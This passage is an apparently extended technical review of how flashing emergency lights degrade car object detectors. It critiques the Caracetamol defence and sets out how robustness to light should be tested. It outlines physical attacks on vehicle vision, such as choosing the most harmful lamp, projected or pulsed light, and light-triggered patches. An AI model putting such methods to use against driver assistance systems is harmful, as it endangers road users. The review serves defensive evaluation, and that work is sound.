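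The denoiser helps YOLOv3 a lot after one kind of fine-tuning and harms it after the other, which is hard to explain. It was trained together with the generator that adds the CycleGAN flashes, so it might have been expected to work best with those. Perhaps the denoiser leaves behind a soft haze that resembles the scripted glow. The difference could also be partly due to chance, because the researchers report only one result for each set-up and do not say how much results vary between training runs.

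SSD's poor result may be due as much to its training as to its design. The learning rate was 0.1 for YOLOv3, 0.01 for Faster R-CNN and 0.0001 for SSD, so the three detectors were not fine-tuned comparably. The researchers leave improving SSD to later work.

The study's headline figures cover only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, as its abstract acknowledges. They are a rise of 0.20 in average confidence, a rise of 0.33 in the lowest confidence, and a fall of 0.33 in the range. Including SSD changes them considerably:

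| Measure | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average without SSD | Average with SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average confidence | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Change in lowest confidence | +0.41 | +0.24 | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Change in range | −0.46 | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.33 | −0.20 |

The "lowest" and "highest" confidences are probably averages, most likely of each video's lowest and highest scores. For YOLOv3 fine-tuned on scripted flashes, the "highest" confidence is 0.67, but 1% of detections score above 0.7, which would be impossible if 0.67 were the single highest score in the footage. If the values are averages over videos, a rise of 0.33 in the "lowest" confidence means that each video's lowest score rose by 0.33 on average, and some videos may still have much lower scores.

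It is difficult to tell how much of the gain comes from the flashes because the experiment didn't include a detector fine-tuned on BDD100K without them. COCO contains all sorts of everyday photographs, so further training on 100,000 road scenes might raise a detector's confidence in cars even if none of the scenes had an emergency lamp. Similarly, Winter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images improved mAP under attack. If plain road images had raised Faster R-CNN from 0.63 to 0.78, for example, the flashes would account for only 0.02 of the 0.17 gain.

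The training and test footage may also overlap. The flash images used to train CycleGAN came from the same YouTube collection as the test footage. The researchers mention a test set but do not say whether it excludes the videos that supplied those images. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so the denoiser may have had an advantage on familiar scenes. This problem does not affect detectors fine-tuned on scripted flashes and tested without the denoiser. Faster R-CNN's rise from 0.63 to 0.80 is therefore more trustworthy than YOLOv3's rise to 0.71.

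### Why the threshold matters

A driver assistance system uses a confidence threshold to decide which detections to accept, so comparing average confidences (0.71 against 0.50) isn't enough. The next table gives the share of YOLOv3's detections that score above each threshold.

| Threshold | Original | Fine-tuned on scripted flashes | Fine-tuned, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 89% | 100% |
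| 0.6 | 42% | 38% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 0% | 7% |

At a score threshold of 0.5, the system keeps 51% of car detections from the original YOLOv3 and all of those from the fine-tuned version with the denoiser. At 0.8, it keeps 24% from the original but only 7% from the fine-tuned version. Caracetamol therefore raises the low scores and lowers the highest ones, leaving 87% of scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

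A carmaker would have to choose the threshold again after installing the fine-tuned detector, because the right threshold depends on how many false detections score above it. This alone is not a serious objection, since a threshold of 0.5 is common and the steadier scores are useful. But if false cars now score 0.65 as well, the carmaker may need a threshold of 0.7, where the system would keep 63 of the 100 detections. Faster R-CNN doesn't have this problem in the published results, where its share above 0.5 rose from 71% to 95% and its share above 0.8 from 28% to 61%.

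The YOLOv3 figures also suggest that the researchers did not test the complete framework. The original YOLOv3's highest confidence was 0.86, while the highest for the version with the denoiser was 0.82. If the combiner kept all the original detections with their scores, the highest confidence could not have fallen. The published scores therefore seem to come from the denoiser and the fine-tuned detector alone. Including the original detector should improve the system's performance at a threshold of 0.8, but it would also add the original's false detections.

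### What confidence leaves out

All the published measures of accuracy describe confidence scores: their average, minimum, maximum and range, and the shares above four thresholds. The researchers also stopped fine-tuning based on average confidence, once ten passes in a row had brought no improvement of at least 0.01. But a network can raise its average confidence without detecting any more objects. For example, a network that gave every box a score of 0.99 would look excellent on nearly all these measures.

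The figures can also leave out frames in which a detector misses the car. Suppose a car is visible in ten frames, and two detectors each score it 0.9 in five of them. In the other five, the first detector scores it 0.3 and the second returns no box. At a threshold of 0.5, both find the car in the same five frames. But if the figures cover only the boxes a detector returns, the first has an average score of 0.6 with half its detections above 0.5, while the second has an average of 0.9 with all its detections above 0.5. The researchers report shares of "detections" and do not say how they counted frames without a box. Reporting the number of frames in which each detector found the car would have removed this ambiguity.

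False detections are the most important omission. The WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University gives the example of a car that brakes hard for a toddler-shaped cardboard box because its maker has set it to react to uncertain detections. Caracetamol could make such errors more common because the denoiser may add shapes that aren't there, the fine-tuned detector may give higher scores to things that aren't cars, and the combiner may pass on the mistakes of both detectors.

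A study of a related task shows why both missed detections and false alarms need to be counted. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors to find the lit blue lamps on emergency vehicles. At a threshold of 0.5, their Faster R-CNN found 92.8% of the vehicles, but about 43 in every 100 vehicles it reported were false (56.7% precision). The researchers rejected it because of these false alarms.

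They preferred RT-DETR, a transformer detector, and added a module to it that emphasises blue areas. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 increased precision in finding groups of lamps from 94.9% to 99.9% but reduced recall from 87.9% to 61%. A carmaker could choose a threshold from figures like these, but not from Caracetamol's results, which cover only one side of the trade-off.

The same study's ABLDataset partly addresses the shortage of data. It contains 3,049 real YouTube images from several European countries, with 10,437 labelled blue lights. The labels mark only the lamps, so somebody would have to add boxes around the vehicles before using the images to train or test a defence like Caracetamol. Feldman and colleagues expect real night images of emergency vehicles to give better results than synthetic ones.

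Caracetamol also lacks a test on ordinary scenes. The researchers list preserving the detector's performance on other objects as a requirement, but they report no mAP for pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, or even for cars without flashing lights nearby. Keeping the original detector should prevent most new misses, but the number of extra false detections on ordinary roads is unknown, and cars spend nearly all their driving time away from emergency lights.

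### Removing flare without retraining

If flare is the main cause of the PaniCar effect, removing it with software might be enough, without changing the detector. The researchers tested four existing flare-removal networks. HTNN is a convolutional network for lens flare, and ILFR is the method from *Improving Lens Flare Removal*. The other two were trained on Flare7K, which has 7,000 synthetic flares, and Flare7K++, which adds 962 recorded ones. The table uses the original detectors, and the delays exclude detection time.

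| Treatment of the frame | Faster R-CNN, average confidence | YOLOv3, average confidence | Delay on an RTX 3090 | Delay on an RTX 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.50 | – | – |
| HTNN | 0.59 | 0.49 | 18.6 ms | 12.3 ms |
| ILFR | 0.44 | 0.50 | 167.4 ms | 102.9 ms |
| Flare7K | 0.57 | 0.30 | 69.6 ms | 41.0 ms |
| Flare7K++ | 0.57 | 0.51 | 69.8 ms | 40.3 ms |
| Caracetamol's denoiser | 0.63 | 0.48 | 5 ms | 4 ms |

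None of the four improved Faster R-CNN, and the largest gain for YOLOv3 was 0.01. Some made detection much worse. Three also took longer than the 33 ms available per frame at 30 frames a second. The fourth, HTNN, was fast enough to run before YOLOv3 on the RTX 6000, where the two would have taken about 28 ms in total, but its lack of benefit is a reason to reject it.

These networks learned to produce pictures that look clean to people, but cleaning a picture can remove details that a detector needs. The researchers also reduced the frames from 1,280 by 720 pixels to 512 by 512 for the timing test. If they did the same before detection, a car 100 pixels wide would have shrunk to 40, which could explain some of the lost confidence.

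Caracetamol's own denoiser helped the original detectors no more than the best of these networks did. It left Faster R-CNN's average confidence unchanged and slightly lowered YOLOv3's. It raised average confidence only when paired with fine-tuned detectors, and the researchers did not test the other flare-removal networks with those detectors, so HTNN or Flare7K++ might have worked just as well. The experiment shows that flare removal alone was a poor defence for these two detectors, but not that Caracetamol's denoiser removes flare better than the other networks.

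Newer papers on flare removal suggest that it helps detection more than earlier work did, but their evidence is thin. *FlareX* (2025) includes pictures in which a detector finds bicycles and motorcycles only after flare removal, and another in which it no longer labels bicycles as motorcycles. *DFDNet* (2025) has similar night-time examples with the detector YOLOv11. These pictures don't show how often flare removal uncovers an object, hides one or creates a false one. The averages in the table above partly reflect those frequencies.

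*LightsOut* (2025) improves existing flare-removal networks by first extending the image beyond its edges, to give them more information about lamps outside the frame. It too shows examples of better detection with YOLOv11. But the method has trouble separating flare from the scene when the whole image is bright or the flare fills much of it. Flare from an emergency vehicle a few metres away can easily fill much of the image, as it did in the PaniCar recordings at three metres. *DFDNet* also notes that large models and heavy computation make flare removal hard to run on small devices.

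### How long does a frame take?

Caracetamol reportedly runs at 30 to 50 frames a second. On the RTX 3090, the denoiser takes 5 ms and the fine-tuned YOLOv3 takes 21 ms, which gives the published total of 26 ms, or 38 frames a second. This total excludes the original YOLOv3, which the full framework also runs on the untouched frame. That network has the same architecture as the fine-tuned one, so it should also take about 21 ms.

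| Detector and graphics card | Published total | Total with the original detector, run in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, RTX 3090 | 26 ms (38 frames a second) | 47 ms (21 frames a second) |
| YOLOv3, RTX 6000 | 20 ms (50 frames a second) | 36 ms (28 frames a second) |
| Faster R-CNN, RTX 3090 | 37 ms (27 frames a second) | 69 ms (14 frames a second) |
| Faster R-CNN, RTX 6000 | 30 ms (33 frames a second) | 56 ms (18 frames a second) |

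The last column is a simple sum and leaves out the combiner. The two detectors could run at the same time, since the original doesn't need to wait for the denoiser. With a second processor or enough spare capacity on the first, the delay might stay close to the published total, though the extra computation would still cost money and use power. With Faster R-CNN, a carmaker could replace the original detector with the fine-tuned one and skip the denoiser. This would keep almost all the gain in confidence with no extra delay, but would lose the original detector's protection.

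Another option is to run the extra networks only near flashing lights, as the first version of Caracetamol did with its classifier. The light detector from Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues takes 4.1 ms per image on a newer graphics card, so the check could add little delay. The check would also prevent the denoiser from altering ordinary scenes. The extra networks would have to keep running for a second or two after each flash, because the lamp is dark between flashes. If the check missed the lights, perhaps because they were red and it had been trained only on blue ones, the car would have no defence.

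### Can an attacker shape the light?

The researchers briefly consider an attacker who tries to defeat Caracetamol itself. They argue that an attacker can't introduce adversarial perturbations into Caracetamol's input because nobody can apply them to emergency lights, but they ran no experiment to support this.

The argument holds for a roof lamp, which cannot set the value of each pixel separately and so cannot reproduce the fine noise that digital attacks use. It is wrong as a general claim about light, because projectors and infrared lamps with patterned films have placed optimised patterns on signs, and pulsed LEDs have produced optimised stripes. An attacker could also combine the flashing lights with a printed patch on the car, or aim Domeke and colleagues' pulsed light at the camera, an attack that requires no knowledge of the detector.

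A lamp can carry an adversarial perturbation through changes in its colour over time, without controlling individual pixels. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) describes a test in which a computer controlled the colour of an ordinary-looking LED bulb, which lit the whole room with one colour at a time. Under a computed sequence of colours, a network that recognises actions in video labelled a person juggling balls as skydiving. The target was not an object detector, and an attack that works through changes over time may have little effect on a detector that processes each frame separately.

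An even simpler attack is to choose among existing lamps instead of optimising the light. In the PaniCar experiments, results differed greatly between two sets of emergency lights, each with seven flash patterns. An attacker with a copy of Caracetamol could film a car with each lamp, run the software on the footage and pick the lamp that makes it fail most often. Fine-tuning on random red and blue glows does not guarantee that the detector will work under the worst lamp on the market.

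If the combiner keeps every detection, an attacker who wants to hide a car must defeat both detectors, one with the denoiser and one without, on the same frame. That is probably harder than defeating either alone. Creating a phantom car becomes easier, because the attacker can target either detector and needs to fool only one.

The tests of AdROD, the defence that generates new detectors for every frame, are a useful model for the testing Caracetamol still needs. Wu and colleagues distinguish a weak attacker, who optimises a pattern against the undefended detector, from a strong one, who optimises it against the whole defence and knows everything except the random numbers drawn while it runs. They count an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly. Caracetamol uses no random numbers that an attacker would have to guess, so a strong attacker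 on Caracetamol would know everything about it. The test could start with a search over realistic lamps, run against the denoiser, both detectors and the combiner together.

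## How should robustness to light be tested?

A test useful to a carmaker would measure how often a detector misses a car under various lights, how long each miss lasts, and how often the detector reports a car that isn't there. The main studies of light each measure only part of this. Tests of adversarial patches and clothing are more developed and offer several lessons.

### What to measure

Average confidence is a poor main measure because it can rise while the detector gets worse at the confidence threshold a car uses. This happened at a threshold of 0.7 when Feldman and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on scripted flashes. Four other measures would be more informative.

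The first measure is mAP on the same scenes with and without the light. The difference is the overall drop caused by the light, and the score without the light shows any accuracy a defence has lost on ordinary scenes.

Testers should also count false detections, preferably per minute of video, and include scenes with a lamp but no car. Otherwise, a detector that reports cars everywhere would look robust.

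The share of missed frames needs a clear definition. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a good one in its physical tests. An attack succeeds in a frame if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlaps the real person with an IoU above 0.5. A frame without any box therefore counts as a miss instead of being left out of the average. A test of light attacks could apply the same rule to cars, at the threshold the carmaker uses.

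The share of missed frames says nothing about their order, so testers also need the longest run of misses. As an illustration, suppose a car travels at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) towards a stopped car with a lamp that flashes at 1.3 Hz. The camera records 30 frames a second, and the detector misses the stopped car for half of each flash cycle:

missed frames in a row = 30 × 0.5 / 1.3 ≈ 12

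distance travelled = 27.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 ≈ 11 metres

If the lamp flashed at 10 Hz instead, the detector would still miss half the frames and could have the same mAP, but each gap would last only one or two frames and cover about 1.4 metres.

The harm from a 10.7-metre gap in detection depends on when it occurs. If the gap starts at the last moment when the car could brake at 7 m/s² and still stop in time, the car brakes 10.7 metres late and hits the stopped car at √(2 × 7 × 10.7) ≈ 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h. The same gap earlier in the approach might do no harm.

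Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026) test sequences of frames in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*. They measure how much confidence varies and how often a label changes within a clip. They also weight errors by severity, so mistaking "stop" for "go" counts ten times as much as a small error in a speed limit. A similar weighting could make a missed car in the vehicle's own lane count more than a missed car parked at the kerb. But their clips last one second, which covers only 1.3 cycles of the emergency lights that Feldman and colleagues measured, so a test of flashing lights needs longer recordings that cover many cycles.

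Tests should also measure whether the detector finds the object, rather than how well an intermediate step works. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attackers had the lowest success rate against NutNet. In the paper's physical tests, another defence, PAD, found the patches but often mistook people for patches too, which led the detector to wrong results. Likewise, a denoiser that removes flashes cleanly may not help the detector find a car.

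### Separating flashing from brightness

Feldman and colleagues compared flashing lights only with the same lights switched off. That comparison can't show whether flashing does anything that a steady lamp would not. The FLASH experiments by Domeke and colleagues are a better model because they also include steady light and random flashing. A full set for emergency lights would have five recordings:

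| Recording | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Car with the lamp fitted but off | Normal miss rate |
| Car with a steady lamp | Effect of brightness, colour and glare |
| Car with a randomly flashing lamp | Effect of flashing without a regular rhythm |
| Car with the lamp's normal flash pattern | Total effect |
| Flashing lamp without a car | False detections caused by the lamp |

Testers should record one steady lamp at the flashing lamp's average brightness and another at its peak. Domeke and colleagues matched their steady light to the illuminance they measured from the pulsed source at the camera. If a slow emergency light is lit half the time, a steady lamp matched to its average would be half as bright as each flash, and might seem harmless only because it is dimmer.

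If the detector misses the car as often under the steady peak light as in the lit frames of the flashing recording, brightness alone can explain the misses. If it misses the car more often in those lit frames, timing also matters, perhaps because the camera's automatic exposure never has time to settle. The random control should keep the number, length and brightness of the flashes the same and change only the gaps between them.

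For faster lights, the recording also has to cover different alignments between the light and the camera. Many cameras sold as 30 frames a second actually record 29.97, so their alignment with a 30 Hz light takes 33 seconds to drift through every position. A ten-second clip might capture only harmless alignments.

### Conditions, repetition and separate footage

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) describes printed stop signs that fooled a detector from some distances and angles but not reliably across a range of them. Later work has undermined its conclusion that such attacks might be no concern in many real situations. The clothes made by Zhang and colleagues hid people from an undefended detector in an average of 99% of frames across the distances tested, when the wearer faced towards or directly away from the camera. But the 2017 study was right to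 vary both distance and angle.

How well a defence works also depends on the viewpoint. Against Zhang and colleagues' most broadly effective clothes, all nine defences failed in more than 80% of frames from the front, and most did better from the side. An average over a full turn therefore overstates how well they work against a person facing the camera. The attack generally weakened at longer distances, but not against the adversarially trained detector, probably because that detector had trouble with small objects. A defence tested only at close range could therefore work less well than expected at the distance where a car has to start braking. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs 55 metres to stop, so a highway test should start well beyond that.

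Tests should cover ambient light from darkness to full daylight. Feldman and colleagues recorded one video at each of ten light levels, 15 minutes apart as evening fell. Other conditions may also have changed during the evening, such as the camera's temperature or the background traffic, and one series of recordings can't separate their effects from those of the light. Repeating the series on several evenings would help, as would testing indoors with the light levels in random order. Testers should also record each condition with automatic exposure, which a car would use, and with fixed exposure, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find.

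A carmaker needs the result for the worst flash pattern as well as the average. Zheng and colleagues report both kinds of figure for patches. A defence called Zmask had a mean average precision of 56.7 for detecting people under attack, but only 6.4 in its worst combination of detector and patch. Another defence, NutNet, had a much smaller gap, with a mean of 76.5 and a worst result of 55.8.

Margins of error should be based on the variation between separate recordings. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so treating each one as a separate test can make results look more precise than they are. A 30-second recording at 30 frames a second has 900 frames but only 39 flashes of a 1.3 Hz lamp, all on one car in one place. Zhang and colleagues' physical success rates are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames, which show only two people.

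Testing can require many separate trials. If a detector passes all ten of ten independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate still extends to 31%. A carmaker would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Small samples also can't establish that synthetic effects match real ones. Joshi and colleagues tested 15 scenarios and found a gap of 2.5% between attack success rates on synthetic and physically recaptured images, with a p-value of 0.18. They could not rule out chance as the cause, but the gap may still be real, and they call for a larger validation.

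Finally, training and test footage should come from different cameras and places. Joshi and colleagues divided their data by sequence, so neighbouring frames of a clip can't end up in both the training and test sets, but clips from the same camera on the same road still could. For flashing lights, it would also be sensible to keep some lamp models out of training, since a detector might learn the glow of one product.

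### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Zhang and colleagues' study shows the risk of testing with old attacks. They optimised patterns for shirts and trousers against different versions of Faster R-CNN, printed them, and filmed people turning in front of a camera. The table gives the attack success rates. Its last column is for a single set of clothes optimised against three models together: the undefended detector, an adversarially trained one, and one that limits unusually strong internal signals.

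| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes made for three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| LGS, which suppresses sharp local detail | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| SAC, which finds and removes patches | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Jedi, which finds and removes patches | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |

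The first set of clothes had a success rate of only 5.5% against the detector defended by adversarial training, so a test with that set alone would have suggested that the training nearly solved the problem. Clothes made for the defended detector raised the rate to 76.6%. The set made for three models succeeded in at least 64.8% of frames against each of the nine defences, seven of which weren't used to design it. The adversarial training in this study used only faint noise, so the result doesn't show that training on large patterns would fail as badly.

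SAC's results are identical to those of the undefended detector, so it presumably never found anything to remove. Testers should record whether a defence acted, because one that does nothing needs a different fix from one that acts and fails. Digital tests can help find strong attacks, but they are unreliable for ranking defences. Jedi was the best defence in the digital test against the set made for three models, but only fifth of nine in the physical test.

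The equivalent test for light would search over the colour, brightness, beam and flash pattern of a lamp or projector, and its position relative to the car. For pulsed light, it would also search over the timing of the pulses relative to the camera's exposures. The search should cover only what somebody could plausibly set up beside a road. It should look for the longest run of misses, or for phantom objects that last, because an attacker gains little from lowering the detector's average confidence.

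The search should also run against the complete defence, including the tracker, and start again whenever the detector's weights change. Winter and colleagues' stored attacks show how misleading the results can be without a new search. After a search in simulation, the testers should film the most harmful settings with real lamps, alongside an equal number of random settings. If the search finds nothing more harmful than the random settings, the defence may be good or the search may be poor, so the results should include the number of settings tried.

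Zheng and colleagues found that PAD largely withstood adaptive patches, and attribute this to its use of a complex segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to compute. This would be much weaker protection against light, which an attacker can tune by trial and error. (PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a car.)

### Do existing benchmarks include flashing light?

DetecBench, the object detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), compares 61 detectors under digital attacks on pixels and under 25 synthetic image corruptions. The corruptions named in the paper include fog, motion blur, low light, and changes in brightness and contrast, but not flashing light or lens flare. The closest to flashing light is the change in brightness, which alters a single image and does not vary over time.

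Its summary score for corruptions is a detector's lowest mAP across all of them at a given severity. Worst-case scores are a good idea, but light needs a separate one, because this score wouldn't reflect robustness to light even if the benchmark included it. Most detectors fail almost completely under certain kinds of motion blur and fog, and those failures set the score. If a detector scored 5 under motion blur, raising its score under flashing light from 15 to 40 would leave the summary score at 5.

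DetecBench offers a reason not to rely on standard adversarial tests. The detectors that were more robust to pixel attacks were not more robust to corruptions, although the corruption scores were so low that a relationship would have been hard to detect. A detector that resists faint noise may therefore be no more robust than others to light from a lamp.

The patch benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is closer to a physical light test. It covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors, with 94,000 digital images and 540 frames taken with a phone. The physical frames show 30 printed patches at five light levels, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, and at six angles from −90° to 90°. The researchers varied the strength of the light but describe no flashing condition. The frames also can't cover every combination of light level, distance and angle, because that would require 90 frames per patch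 and there are 18 on average.

Joshi and colleagues include glare and lens flare and keep frames in order, but their simulated disturbances last two to five seconds. Each clip lasts one second, so the glare can't go through a cycle of flashes within it. Therefore, none of the three benchmarks describes a test with flashing light. Adding one would require video, because separate images can't be used to measure consecutive missed detections.

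### When does a missed detection become a driving error?

Even a good detector test doesn't show what the car would do. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, using printed attacks on stop signs. They filmed attacked signs at distances from 45 to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors found them. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controls, and randomly deleted sign detections to match the measured rates. The attacks succeeded in up to 71.2% of frames, but the car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

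The main reason was that the attacks worked poorly at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one of the attacks on YOLOv3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was following the sign in time for the car to brake.

The 71.2% figure also makes the attack look more effective than it was. It is YOLOv2's average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 never detected even a normal sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the normal sign was 66.4%, so the attack added less than 5 percentage points. A test of robustness to light therefore has to include the miss rate with the lamp off.

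The same simulation method would underestimate the effect of a flashing lamp. If software deletes half the detections at random, the chance that it deletes every detection in a given run of 12 frames is 1 in 4,096. A lamp that flashes at 1.3 Hz and hides the car for half of each cycle produces such a gap about once per cycle. A simulation of flashing light should therefore replay the recorded order of hits and misses or, better, generate the camera images.

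Attacks on detectors can still be harmful. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the rest of its software, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), altered stop signs delayed automatic braking in the CARLA driving simulator, and the car passed the sign. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), another simulation study of stop-sign attacks, reports that the outcome can depend on speed as well as on the tracker.

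The effect of an attack can depend heavily on whether the system keeps past detections in memory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial sign-reading systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car passes it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign. The same kind of memory could cover the 11-metre gap in the example above, if the car had already detected the stopped vehicle. But vehicles move, so software can't safely keep one in memory for as long as a sign. A phantom car would also stay in memory after a single false detection.

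Simulation lets a carmaker repeat an approach thousands of times, starting the flash at a different moment each time, to find the cases in which a gap in detection coincides with the last chance to brake. But the simulated camera may not accurately reproduce flare, automatic exposure or the merging of exposures. A track test uses the real camera, the real brakes and any radar the car has, with a soft dummy in place of the stopped car. Domeke and colleagues tested OpenPilot with the real camera and software, but the car was parked, so the test could not show any effect on braking.

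On a track, each run with the lamp flashing should have a matching run with the lamp off, because some systems brake late for stationary vehicles even without a flashing lamp. Testers should record the distances at which the car warns the driver and starts to brake, and its speed when it reaches the dummy vehicle. A few runs should also have the lamp flashing beside an empty lane, to check whether the car brakes unnecessarily.

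## Do the gains carry over to other cameras, hardware and roads?

A carmaker may change the cameras and chips in a car model over the years, and it sells the car in countries with different roads and emergency lights. A detector trained to cope with flashing lights will therefore often run in different conditions from those in its tests.

Feldman and colleagues found the PaniCar effect in footage from all seven of their driver assistance cameras, so the problem carries over between cameras. This doesn't show that a fix would carry over too, since a detector trained on footage from one of those cameras might still fail on the other six.

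The gain from training is the ordinary detector's miss rate minus the trained detector's miss rate, both measured on the same system under the same light. The numbers below are invented to show why a tester needs both rates.

| Camera | Ordinary detector misses | Trained detector misses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, used in training | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| B | 15% | 14% | 1 point |
| C | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

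On camera B, the lamp does little harm to either detector, so the training contributes almost nothing. A tester who ran only the trained detector would get a lower miss rate than on camera A and might wrongly conclude that the training had carried over perfectly. On camera C, the lamp is as harmful as on camera A, and most of the gain from training is lost.

Changing the detector can also shrink the gain, as with SSD, whose confidence rose much less with Caracetamol than YOLOv3's did.

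The Caracetamol experiment comes closest to a test across cameras. The fine-tuning images came from one driving dataset and the test footage from YouTube videos shot with various cameras, so Faster R-CNN's confidence still rose overall when the cameras changed. But the researchers pooled the results, so a large gain on some cameras could hide a loss on others. None of the main studies of light measures a trained detector's gain again after changing only the camera.

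### A different camera

The same blue lamp can produce different colours in two cameras because their colour filters pass different mixtures of light. Some driving cameras use clear filters instead of green ones to collect more light at night. Clear filters let through the blue light that green filters mostly block, so the pixels behind them saturate much sooner. A detector fine-tuned on red and blue glows from an ordinary camera would have to handle white patches that were rare in its training images.

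It also matters whether the new camera has an infrared filter. If it does, a detector trained to recognise signs under an infrared lamp gains nothing from that training, and may do slightly worse because it has learned to accept purple and orange signs that no longer occur. If the old camera had a filter and the new one doesn't, the images will contain tints that were absent from the detector's training.

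A real camera may respond to a flashing lamp by shortening its exposure, which affects the whole picture, whereas software that pastes a synthetic flash onto a photograph usually leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. If the camera halves its exposure, the sensor collects half as much light from the car's dark bodywork. Cameras also adjust at different speeds. An emergency lamp that flashes at 1.3 Hz can stay on for about 12 frames in a row. A camera that adjusts in 3 frames has a steady exposure for most of the flash, while one that needs 30 frames never finishes adjusting. The detector would receive quite different sequences of images from these two cameras, even if they had the same lens and sensor.

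The best evidence is for the ISP, though that evidence concerns attacks. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), one camera photographed altered images on a monitor. The researchers fed the raw captures to different ISPs and then to an image classifier, so the lens and sensor stayed the same. The table gives the success rates of attacks made for two of the ISPs. Each range shows the paper's two figures for a transfer to another ISP.

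| Attack made for | Bilateral Filter ISP | Demosaicing ISP | Movidius Myriad 2 | ARM Mali C71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral Filter ISP | 97.3% | 94.3–97.3% | 29.8–44.8% | 18.9–32.4% |
| Demosaicing ISP | 40.4–66.6% | 98.2% | 25.2–45.3% | 23.3–35.1% |

Both attacks' success rates fell by more than half on the Movidius and ARM processors. The attack made for the Bilateral Filter ISP worked almost as well on the Demosaicing ISP, but the Demosaicing attack was much less effective on the Bilateral Filter ISP. The researchers also designed a version of each attack to affect only one ISP. These versions succeeded just as often on their target ISP and in at most 7.0% of cases on any other.

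These results concern a classifier and carefully optimised images, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary roof lamp would affect a detector after a change of ISP. They do give reason to distrust defence tests that reuse stored attack images after the ISP has been replaced. The attacks may fail because they were optimised for the old ISP, which would make the trained detector look more robust than it is. A carmaker that changes the ISP needs to compute the attacks again with the new one in place.

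An attacker can also plan for an unknown camera. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed a printed patch meant to be harmless until a trigger activates it, such as coloured light projected onto a stop sign. Their attacker does not know the camera's brand, resolution or lens, so they varied colour and brightness while optimising the patch, much as a defender varies training images. Combining a patch with light also complicates defence, because a detector trained on patches and on coloured light separately may never have seen a patch that works only under green light.

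### Cameras that handle flashes differently

In the eight cameras that Domeke and colleagues tested with FLASH, pulsed light darkened the image, brightened it or reduced contrast in part of it. If a carmaker fine-tunes a detector on darkened frames from one of these cameras and the next supplier's camera brightens instead, the detector will have been trained on the wrong fault.

A sensor with split pixels removes part of the problem without any training. Each pixel has separate areas for bright and dim light, which record at the same time, so a pulse can't reach one exposure and miss the other. Domeke and colleagues exclude such designs from their attack for this reason. Training against badly merged exposures wouldn't help on such a camera, but the driver would still be better protected, although lens flare would remain a problem.

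Some sensors are built to suppress LED flicker, usually by keeping the exposure long enough to catch each pulse. If an LED lamp is lit for 2 ms in every 10 ms, a 1 ms exposure that starts at a random moment catches some of its light only 30% of the time, while an 8 ms exposure always does. The longer exposure makes a brake light or traffic signal appear lit in every frame. But it does little for an emergency lamp flashing at 1.3 Hz, which may stay dark for 385 ms, longer than 11 whole frames. A flicker-suppressing sensor therefore probably won't prevent the PaniCar effect, and its longer exposure is also more likely to catch a deliberate pulse.

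The carmaker could test the gain directly and fairly cheaply by mounting several cameras side by side, filming the same car with the lamp on and off, and running the ordinary and trained detectors on every recording. Training on all the cameras but one and testing on the one left out would estimate the gain on a future camera. To examine the ISP alone, the carmaker could save raw images from one camera and process them in several ways, as in the 2021 experiment.

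### A different chip

Researchers usually train and test a detector with weights stored as 16- or 32-bit numbers. To save time and power, a carmaker may convert them to 8-bit integers before installing the detector in a car, a step called quantisation. In a simple version, the software replaces each weight w with:

stored weight = s × round(w / s)

Here s is the gap between neighbouring values. If the weights run from −1 to 1 and there are 255 values, s is about 0.008 and the error in each weight is at most 0.004. Across millions of weights, these errors can slightly change a detection's confidence.

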